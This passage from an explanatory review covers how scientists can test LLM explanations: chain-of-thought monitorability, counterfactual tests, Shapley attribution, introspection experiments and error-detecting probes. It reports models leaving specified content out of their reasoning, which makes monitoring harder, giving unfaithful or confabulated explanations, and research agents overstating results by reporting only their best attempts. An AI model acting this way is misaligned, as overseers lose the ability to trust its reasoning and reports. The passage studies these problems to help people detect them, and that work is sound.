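OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined which stages of development make models better at answering without written reasoning. Base models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, could do more without it, and some architectural changes also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could instead give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies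 for how much an observer can learn from the reasoning. But it expects more capable models to be harder to monitor this way, because better pretraining, which every developer wants, improves their ability to do without written reasoning.

Tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that this is happening quickly. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without any written working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the same student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when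 told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without instructions.

A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may still use the reasoning it does write. A laboratory can get some idea of how much the written steps matter for its own task by giving the model the same 100 questions with reasoning switched on and off. If accuracy falls from 90% to 30% without reasoning, most of the right answers needed the written steps. If it falls only to 88%, the steps may have contributed very little, and reading them can show whether the argument is valid but gives little evidence of how the model reached the answer.

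With an open-weight model, the laboratory can also insert a mistake halfway through the reasoning, let the model continue, and see whether the mistake carries through to the answer. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models, and Young reports that the effect varied a lot between tasks. A model might depend on its reasoning for stoichiometry but not for recalling a melting point, so the laboratory can't assume that the result of one test holds for all its work.

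Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can be informative even if it doesn't exactly mirror the model's computation. If the chemist finds a wrong molecular weight in step three, she has good reason to recheck the answer, though finding no mistake is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

### Changing the factor that the explanation names

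A counterfactual test checks a single explanation. The chemist changes the factor that the explanation names, leaves everything else alone, and asks again in a new conversation. For the 20 melting points, there are two useful versions:

- Change the drying times of the three low samples from 8 hours to 24. If the model still removes them, drying time was not the reason, or not the only one.
- Restore the drying times and change the three melting points to 188 °C. If the model now keeps the samples, their values affected the decision even though the explanation never mentioned them.

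The model's output varies randomly between runs, so the chemist should run each version perhaps 20 times. Suppose the model removes the low samples in 19 of 20 runs with the original data, in 18 of 20 with longer drying times, and in 2 of 20 with changed melting points. Drying time, the stated reason, then had almost no effect on the model's choice, while melting point, the unstated reason, had a large effect.

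Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) automated versions of this test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They trained an editor to insert words that changed a model's prediction, then checked whether the model's new explanation mentioned those words. They also built new inputs from only the reasons in an explanation and checked whether the model still made the same prediction.

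Changing one factor at a time can miss a real cause. Suppose a sample has both a short drying time and a low value, and either is enough for the model to remove it. The model will still remove the sample if the chemist corrects only the drying time. The chemist can catch this by changing both. Young, citing Parcalabescu and Frank, notes that different tests can also disagree about the same explanations. An explanation can also name the right input but the wrong process, as when a model describes carrying the one but adds the numbers in another way. To study the process, researchers have to examine or alter the model's activations, for example by injecting a concept and asking the model what it detects.

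The chemist can also test the model without planting a hint or knowing the answer, by asking "Does amide A melt at a higher temperature than amide B?" and, in a separate conversation, "Does amide B melt at a higher temperature than amide A?" If the model says yes both times, at least one answer is wrong, however convincing its argument. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats such contradictory answers as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, particularly if the model changes its line of argument to reach the same answer. It found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

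### Dividing the credit between passages

Input attribution divides the credit for an answer among the parts of the prompt. It relies on how the model behaves when those parts change, so the model doesn't have to explain its answer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) mentions SHAP, a widely used attribution method based on Shapley values from game theory.

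Suppose the software retrieves two passages about the chemist's amide, and the model answers "187 °C". The software reruns the question with every combination of passages and records the probability of that answer:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "187 °C" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Adding A to an empty prompt raises the probability by 0.3, but adding it when B is already there raises it by 0.6. The Shapley value averages these gains over every order in which the passages could arrive. For passage i among a set N of n passages, it is

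φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other passages and v(S) is the probability with only those passages in the prompt. With two passages, each of the two possible sets gets a weight of one half:

φ_A = ½(0.5 − 0.2) + ½(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.45

φ_B = ½(0.3 − 0.2) + ½(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.25

The values add up to 0.70, the gain from having both passages rather than neither. The passages add 0.3 and 0.1 on their own, so the remaining 0.3 comes from combining them. Perhaps A gives the melting point under an old name for the compound, and B links that name to the modern one. The Shapley value splits this joint effect equally between them.

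A simpler method removes one passage at a time and records how far the probability falls. It can be badly wrong when passages repeat each other. If A and B both state the melting point, and either alone raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, removing one has no effect, so this method gives each passage a score of zero, while the Shapley value gives each 0.35.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of passages. Ten passages have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million, so software usually estimates the values from a random sample of orders. If the service doesn't provide token probabilities, a chemist can instead use the share of repeated answers that give 187 °C. With 100 answers for each of the four combinations above, each Shapley value would have a standard error of about 0.04, which is small enough to show that both passages mattered.

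A high value means that a passage influenced the answer, but the passage may be wrong or the model may have misread it. If A reports the melting point of the hydrochloride salt, it may have a value of 0.45 because it led the model to a wrong answer. The value still gives the chemist a reason to read A first. Attribution can also reveal that a cited passage had little influence on the answer. If the model cites B but B has a value near zero, the answer probably came from A or from training.

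### Why attention weights are weaker evidence

Some tools highlight the words to which a model "attended" most. In each layer, the model uses attention to mix information from different tokens. Atakishiyev and colleagues give the standard formula:

Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each token, the layer computes three lists of numbers, which are stored in Q, K and V, and d is the length of the lists in Q and K. The softmax produces the attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1 for each token. The weights determine how much of each token's list in V goes into the mixture.

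The attention weights alone don't show how much each token contributed, because that also depends on V. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2. They contribute 0.08 and 0.40, so the second token contributes five times as much with a quarter of the weight. Real values are long lists of numbers, but the same thing can happen. Every layer also has many sets of weights, and after a few layers the list at the word "amide" contains information from other words, so attention to that position isn't simply attention to that word.

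Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, using older and smaller networks. They could often find very different weights that led to almost the same prediction, which suggests that the original weights were not the only possible explanation for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping in artificial weights doesn't prove that the learned ones were uninformative. This objection is fair, but it shows only that attention may explain an answer. To find out whether a passage mattered, a scientist can remove it and check whether the answer changes.

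### When a model writes up its own research

Scientists increasingly let LLM agents run experiments and write the reports. Each report is an explanation, because it describes what the agent did and why the result supports the conclusion. It can be internally consistent and still misdescribe the experiments.

An agent can report only accurate numbers and still exaggerate its results by omitting its less successful attempts. Suppose it tries 40 variations, none of which has any real effect, and reports only the best. If random noise has a standard deviation of one point, the best of the 40 will appear about 2.2 points better than average.

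A reviewer should therefore ask for the complete log as well as the report. The log should show how many experiments the agent ran, which ones it left out of the report, and whether it put as much effort into tuning the comparison method as its own. Rerunning the winning experiment several times with new random seeds also helps, because a lucky result will usually shrink. The software should record the log automatically, because a log written by the agent would only be a second account from the same source.

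### How explanations affect readers

An explanation is useful if it helps the reader accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In several controlled studies, however, explanations made readers more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI assistant that was about as accurate as they were. People did better with the assistant than alone, but explanations didn't add to the benefit. The explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's recommendation whether or not it was right.

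*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with LLMs. In an experiment with 308 participants, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. This is encouraging, but a well-written false explanation won't contain an obvious contradiction to warn the reader.

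Overall accuracy can hide a rise in the number of wrong answers readers accept. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. Without explanations, readers accept 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, so they make 66 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 85% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, so they make 75 correct decisions. However, they now accept 13 wrong answers instead of 10. That may be a good trade for a chemist choosing a heating bath, but it isn't for one building a database.

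*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested how well eighty people checked factual claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from a search. People were about equally accurate with either and faster with the explanations, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing arguments for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance, but did not clearly work better than showing the search passages.

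Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 people across five studies solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when following them took much less effort than solving the maze. Similarly, a scientist can check an explanation like "the value is in the second row of the table on page 4" in seconds, while "amides of this size usually melt in this range" takes much longer to check and may be just as persuasive.

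Most participants in these studies were not scientists working on their own problems, and experts may be harder to persuade. But expertise doesn't guarantee more checking. The NASA scientists who tested PaperTrail changed their drafts about as much with it as with ordinary source links.

### Illusions of understanding

Even a correct explanation can leave readers with a false idea of how much they understand. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett made this argument in *Nature* in 2024, and explained it in an interview for Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*. They worry that scientists will end up "producing more while understanding less", and describe three illusions:

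- Explanatory depth: people mistake knowledge they can get from someone or something else for their own. Crockett and Messeri's paper cites studies in which people who used a search engine, or students who used an AI assistant, overestimated what they knew.
- Exploratory breadth: scientists mistake the questions that AI can answer well for all the questions worth asking.
- Objectivity: scientists assume that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, although it reflects the people and data behind it.

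Crockett adds that if many laboratories use the same few models, one error can spread to all those laboratories. Fixing hallucinations would not remove these risks. A chemist with a perfectly accurate assistant could still lose the ability to tell when a question was badly posed.

There is some evidence that AI narrows research. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the papers that used AI covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. Most of the AI in those papers was older than today's LLMs, and the comparison can't rule out that AI attracted researchers to fields that were already crowded and rich in data.

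One reply to Messeri and Crockett is that scientists have always relied on other people's knowledge. A chemist uses a crystallographer's structure without being able to derive it, and feels more knowledgeable for having a good colleague nearby. Nguyen's answer to the Fields medallists, that communities can work through results no individual fully grasps, also applies here. Duede's distinction between discovery and justification suggests another reply, since someone who uses an LLM only to find ideas, and then tests them, doesn't need to understand how it found them.

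These replies show that relying on AI can be reasonable, but they don't show that people will notice what they have failed to understand. A crystallographer has a professional reputation to protect and can tell the chemist that a question makes no sense, whereas an LLM may just answer it. Duede's distinction also doesn't remove the illusion of breadth, because tests can justify every result in a field without addressing the questions researchers have neglected.

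The illusion of depth is easier for an individual to detect. In an experiment by Rozenblit and Keil (2002), people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, tried to explain them in detail, and then lowered their ratings. A chemist who has read an LLM's account of why an amide breaks down above pH 9 can test their understanding by writing out the mechanism from memory and predicting how a bulkier side group would change the rate. If they can't, the explanation may still be correct, but they don't yet understand it well enough to defend it in a paper.

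## Testing whether a model can report its own internal states

A chemist who gets a melting point of 187 °C from an LLM would want to know where the number came from. If the model could truthfully report whether it had recalled the value, estimated it from similar amides or guessed, the chemist would know whether to look for the paper, check the comparison or measure the compound. Any chat assistant will answer the question, but conversation alone can't show whether the answer comes from introspection.

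### Why asking is not enough

People also misreport the causes of their choices. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected examples in a 1977 review, *Telling more than we can know*. In one, shoppers were asked to pick the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the right-hand pair almost four times as often as the left-hand pair. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. A sincere but false account like this is called a confabulation. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often work out why they did something from common ideas about what causes such behaviour, much as an onlooker would.

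An LLM has plenty of material for confabulation, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts. A commenter on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that learning to imitate people who introspect is only training in acting. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that a model isn't introspecting when it describes how it wrote a creative text. They do accept a more modest example of introspection, in which a model correctly infers its own temperature setting. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* sets a stricter standard, under which introspection has to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Researchers call this advantage privileged access. The temperature example doesn't meet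 this standard, because a reader could also infer a high temperature from erratic text.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by training a model to predict its own behaviour. A typical question was whether the model's reply to a given prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better than the second did, although only on simple tasks.

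Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out two limits of this result. The training may have created the ability, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary assistants. A model can also predict its own reply by running the calculation that would produce it, without examining any internal state.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open-weight models without training them to introspect. The probability a model assigns to a sentence directly measures what it has learned about grammar, so the study compared these probabilities with the model's answers to questions such as "Is this sentence grammatical?" A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. This is compatible with the result from Binder and colleagues, who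 trained their models to introspect. A chemist using an ordinary assistant is closer to the situation that Song and colleagues tested.

### Injecting a concept

Both experiments compared a model's answers with its outputs or probabilities. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic and first published his experiments in October 2025, instead created an internal state and asked the model about it. His method, concept injection, has four steps:

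1. Give the model the request "Tell me about bread" and record its activation at one layer just before it replies. Subtract the average activation for the same request with other words. The difference, v, represents the concept of bread.
2. Explain to the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Meanwhile, add v to the activations at the chosen layer.
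4. Repeat the question without the injection.

If h is the original activation and α is the strength of the injection, the new activation is

h′ = h + αv

Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own text.

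Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The standard Claude models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection, which puts the false-positive rate below about 3% by the rule of three. A report was therefore good evidence of an injection, but the lack of a report was only weak evidence against one. If half the trials contain an injection and the model reports a fifth of them, the lack of a report lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

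The model failed in different ways depending on the strength of the injection. After a weak injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". After a strong injection of "dust", it described a speck of dust as if it could see one. Even the successful replies contained details that nobody could verify, such as constellations "appearing vividly in my processing". Lindsey considers only the model's detection and naming of the concept to have been tested, and warns that it may have confabulated the rest.

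Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a problem a laboratory might face. He inserted the word "bread" where it made no sense in a conversation, as if the model had written it. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional and gave a reason for it. This is good evidence that the model's account depended on its earlier activations. However, its claim that it had intended the word was false, because Lindsey had written it.

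### Repeating the experiment on open models

Only Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude, so other researchers have turned to open-weight models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts on two of the largest such models. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-authored, looked for the computation behind the models' reports. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, by an independent researcher, found no effect. The studies measured success differently, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

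| Study | Model | What the rate measures | With injection | Without injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Detected and named | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Detected | 3.6–53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Detected | 4.3–31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* | Llama 3.1 405B | Detected and named | 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 |
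| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Detected | 39% | 0% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Average probability of "yes", with an informative prompt | 39.9% | 0.8% |

The two studies of Llama 3.1 405B mostly injected concepts at different depths, which could explain much of the apparent contradiction between their results. The failed replication ran its 400 trials at layer 84 of 126, with some further attempts at layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald had their best results at layer 30, while at layer 80 the model named the right concept in only 0.7% of coherent replies. The failed replication also used just two concepts and a compressed version of the model. Its author suspects instead that Anthropic's post-training gives Claude an ability that Llama lacks.

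The higher detection rates also need some caution, because Lederman and Mahowald calculated them from coherent replies only and kept any setting where at least 5% of replies were coherent. A detection rate of 30% can therefore be based on a small fraction of the trials.

### Detection without identification

The models Lederman and Mahowald tested often reported an injection and then named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words with no clear relation to the injected concepts. This suggests that the models detected that something unusual had happened but had no access to what it was.

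Two further results support this. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, the detection rate hardly changed, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. Qwen also usually took longer to name the right concept than a wrong one, probably because continued injection pushed the text towards the concept until Qwen produced the right word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people detect a real signal that something has happened and then invent an explanation for it.

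Injection also made Qwen more likely to agree with strange suggestions. At one layer and strength where detection worked well, it reported the feeling of having hands 29% of the time, and answered yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected injections in itself at a higher rate than either of these, and that difference is the evidence for detection. At many other layers there was no such difference, and the model was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

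### The effect of the prompt

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected the concept only while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation, and stopped before asking the question. This ruled out the simple explanation that the model was reacting to an injection still in progress. Any trace of the concept had to come from the stored results of that earlier processing.

With a plain question, the injection raised the average probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Adding a document that explained how a model could access its earlier computations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. In the model's intermediate layers, a "yes" signal was strong after an injection but faded shortly before the output, so the model can deny an injection even when it contains information about it.

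When the question only asked whether some concept seemed especially salient, meaningless filler text of the same length as the informative document worked best, giving 84% accuracy. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Questions that wrongly described the intervention as retraining worked about as well as accurate ones, which suggests that the model couldn't identify what kind of change the researchers had made.

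A scientist therefore can't assume that a more informative prompt will make a model's self-report more truthful, because the prompt may only change how likely the model is to answer yes.

### The mechanism behind the reports

Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of features, which are patterns of activity that a separate tool picks out inside the model. "Gate" features push the answer towards "no" by default. Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carrier" features each respond a little to particular injections. Together they suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes".

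To test this explanation, the researchers injected concepts but reset the most important gates to their values from trials without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected trials into ordinary ones produced false reports of an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore cause much, but not all, of the behaviour. Naming the concept relied mostly on later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection and naming are separate.

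The ability came from post-training. The base model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training, false reports fell to nearly zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Small changes to Gemma also had large effects on its reports. Removing the pattern of activity that drives refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a weaker injection strength, and raised false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained pattern raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false positives. Macar and colleagues conclude that models can detect more than they report by default. This also means that a developer can change what a model reports about itself by changing how likely it is to answer yes.

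### Whether this counts as introspection

Part of the effect may come from the model's uncertainty. *Introspection or entropy?*, a study of 14 open-weight models, found that injections also shift answers to unrelated questions, and that the size of the shift depends on how confident the model was beforehand. Lindsey saw no such shift in Claude, but he used questions whose default answer was no. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no shift on questions with obvious answers, but a shift of up to 25.8 percentage points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. These harder questions are the fairer comparison, because a model also has little basis for answering whether it contains an injected thought.

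Singh and colleagues make a broader objection. They argue that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. First, the right answers must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone (the privileged-access condition). Second, the model must perform a second-order computation, meaning one about another of its own computations. A model that labels a film review as positive relies on its activations to do so, but nobody would call that introspection.

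Singh and colleagues applied the first condition to a test called biofeedback. Researchers run sentences through a model, sort them into two groups by the activations they produce, and show the model some of the sentences with their group labels. The model then has to label new sentences. The original study used descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and its labels came from a probe trained to tell the two apart, so a model could succeed just by judging the behaviour. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels before training the probe, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always choosing the more common label. This shows that success on the original test wasn't evidence of introspection. It doesn't prove that the models lack introspection, since the shuffled labels may pick out a pattern that no part of the model uses.

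In a related test, Gemma 3 27B had to predict how strongly its activations favoured a fact it had learned over a contradictory one in the prompt. It was right 48% of the time. A simple classifier that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the classifier had 450 training examples and Gemma saw only 30, but it shows that the answer could be partly predicted from the input alone.

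Concept injection meets the privileged-access condition automatically, because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues questioned whether it meets the second condition. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. They also gave the model three possible answers: a change to the text, a change to the activations, or no change. Llama 3.1 70B had detected injections well with two options, but with three it performed near chance and mostly chose "a change to the activations". Gemma mostly chose "no change". Both results are consistent with a general detector of anything unusual, which needn't involve monitoring internal states.

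Defenders have several replies. Lindsey found that Claude models could name an injected concept while correctly copying out the sentence they were reading, so they didn't simply confuse the two. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their three-way test on Claude. A tendency to say yes can't explain success on questions without a yes-or-no answer, such as which of five sentences contained the injection. Macar and colleagues cite an experiment by Godet in which a model did better than chance on such a question. They also cite Morris and Plunkett, who worry that an intervention could produce an accurate report directly, rather than through the state the report describes. Even so, Morris and Plunkett consider detection the strongest test so far, because an injected concept such as bread has no direct connection with the idea of an injection.

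*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviewed a year of this research and repeated the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. He accepts that the most plausible candidates for introspection are models that outsiders can't inspect, but argues that the companies that make them should have to show that those models are different. That seems right. Macar and colleagues have made it hard to dismiss detection as a habit of saying yes, at least in Gemma, but a circuit that detects anomalies still falls short of a general ability to report internal states.

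Whether a model performs a second-order computation matters for claims about what kind of system it is, but much of this dispute doesn't affect a chemist's decision. To decide whether to rely on a melting point the model gives, the chemist needs to know only whether the model's report on its internal state is more accurate than what an outsider could infer from the question and the answer.

### Which self-reports a scientist can test

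Detecting an injection is very different from knowing where a melting point came from. Researchers added a strong pattern unrelated to the conversation and usually told the model to expect one. When a model makes up the melting point "187", no outside pattern enters the calculation, so an anomaly detector may have nothing to detect. The open models also usually failed to name the injected content, which is the kind of content the chemist is asking about.

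Defenders can point to evidence that models have better access to some of their other states. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that models keep a privileged set of internal representations available for reporting and reasoning. But they also find a much larger amount of automatic processing beneath these representations. The recall of a number could belong to either the privileged set or the automatic processing.

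A sensible rule is to use a self-report only when it predicts something the chemist can check, and then to rely on the check.

| What the model reports | How to check it |
|---|---|
| It would give the same value again | Ask in 20 new conversations |
| It is 80% sure | Compare its stated confidence with its accuracy on known values |
| It removed samples because of their drying time | Change the drying times and ask again |
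| It searched a database or ran a calculation | Read the software's log |
| It recalled the value from a particular paper | Find the paper, which can confirm the value but not that the model recalled it |
| It felt uncertain while writing the answer | No direct check |

Some tests of self-knowledge don't need a self-report. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes one in which a model retakes a test without seeing its earlier answers, but is told which ones were right. A model that can anticipate its own answers should repeat the right ones and change the wrong ones. The study found only a limited form of this self-knowledge.

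The chemist can also test the model's reports of whether it recalled a value or estimated it, which matter most here. Suppose the laboratory has measured the melting points of 50 amides and never published them. The model can't have recalled those values, so any report that it did is false. The chemist mixes these amides with 50 compounds whose melting points appear in standard handbooks, then asks the model for each melting point and whether it recalled or estimated it. If the model reports recalling 46 of the handbook values and 9 of the unpublished ones, at least 18% of its reports on the unpublished compounds are false.

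Although 87 of the 100 reports match what the chemist would expect, the model could have inferred most of them from how familiar each name looked. To test this, the chemist can give only the names to a different model and ask which melting points are likely to be in a handbook. If that model gets 85 right, the first model's reports add almost no information beyond what can be inferred from the names. They may still help to sort a long list, but the chemist shouldn't cite them as evidence of where any value came from.

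## Reading internal activations for signs of error

A researcher who has a model's weights can train a probe (a small classifier) to look for signs of error in the model's activations, instead of asking the model whether it recalled a melting point or guessed it. A probe could work even where introspection fails, because the model doesn't have to be able to report these signs.

### Training and testing a probe

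Suppose a group uses an open-weight model to supply melting points for thousands of compounds. It could build a probe in six steps:

1. Ask the model for 2,000 melting points that handbooks list, and keep the answers exactly as the model wrote them.
2. Label each answer right or wrong, using a tolerance chosen in advance (within 3 °C, say).
3. Run each question and answer through the model and record the activation at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the answer.
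4. Fit a logistic classifier to 1,200 of the labelled activations.
5. Use another 400 to choose the layer and a threshold, such as the score that only 10% of right answers exceed. Keep the last 400 for a final test.
6. Test the finished probe, with the same threshold, on a different kind of question, such as boiling points or another family of compounds.

The classifier is

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

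Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. For example, if the activation has two numbers, 0.8 and −0.2, with weights of 2 and 1 and b = −0.5, the sum is 1.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.9, which gives p = 0.71.

Fitting the classifier means choosing w and b to minimise the average of

−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

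where y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Software normally adds a penalty for large weights. An activation in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers, which is more than the group has labelled answers, so without the penalty the classifier could fit its training data perfectly by exploiting coincidences.

The best layer for detecting errors tends to be near the middle of the model or somewhat later. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) found the best layer between layers 13 and 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral models, and between layers 19 and 25 of 28 in a Qwen model.

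All this requires model weights, so a scientist can't probe a closed commercial model directly. *Grounding Probes* (2026) explores a partial workaround, which is to run the closed model's text through an open-weight "observer" model and probe the observer's activations. But the observer can only help with facts it has learned, and it has usually learned fewer than the commercial model.

### Flagging invented details in long answers

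Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score each token as the model writes it. They asked models for long, detailed answers on topics such as biology, court cases and famous people. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for every name, date, place and citation, and labelled each as supported or not. A name's score was the highest score among its tokens.

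On Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, while semantic entropy reached 0.71. The probe did equally well on medical questions of a kind absent from its training data. It also reached an AUROC of 0.86 for detecting wrong answers to mathematics problems, although its training labels covered only details such as names and dates. Adding small trainable changes to the model itself (LoRA) raised the AUROC on long answers to 0.90.

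At a threshold that flagged 10% of the supported details, the linear probe caught 65% of the invented ones and the LoRA version caught 72%. Obeso and colleagues don't consider this good enough for practical use. When they used the scores to make a model abstain from risky answers, a worthwhile reduction in false answers also meant losing about half of the correct ones.

The labels were also imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling procedure caught 81% of the errors but also marked 16% of the unchanged details as unsupported. The probes learned from labels like these, and their reported scores measure agreement with them.

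Probes have less of an advantage on short answers. On trivia questions, a linear probe on the eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.92, slightly below the 0.94 from measuring how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. A group that wants to screen literature summaries therefore needs labelled summaries, which take much longer to check than trivia answers.

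Obeso and colleagues also tested their probes on text from other models, and the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. This supports using a separate model as an observer. But all the probes did worse on text from larger models, probably because that text contains facts that a smaller model can't recognise.

### What a probe can learn instead of errors

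A detector can score well on one dataset without detecting errors. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a clear case in RAGTruth, a widely used collection of answers based on supplied documents. RAGTruth mixes question answering, summarising, and turning database records into prose. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses on the database task, 52% on question answering and 46% on summarising, so a detector could raise its score just by recognising the task.

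A rule that flags every database answer and nothing else gets an AUROC of 0.71 on this collection without checking any claims. ReDeEP, then a leading detector, scored 0.73 to 0.75. Within the database task, where the rule cannot distinguish between answers, one version of ReDeEP scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The database prompts use JSON, a distinctive format, and a simple probe could identify them from the model's activations every time, so a detector could score well on the full collection by recognising the format.

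The detectors failed on new data. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, a logistic probe that had scored 0.80 on RAGTruth scored 0.51, and ReDeEP scored 0.52.

In other studies, transfer was sometimes better and sometimes just as poor. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained probes on competition mathematics and tested them on school science questions. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) moved probes between trivia and biomedical questions. *TriLens* (2026) introduced a detector that uses information from every layer and compared it with an older probe on four benchmarks.

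| Study | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues | Answers based on documents | Reading comprehension | 0.51 |
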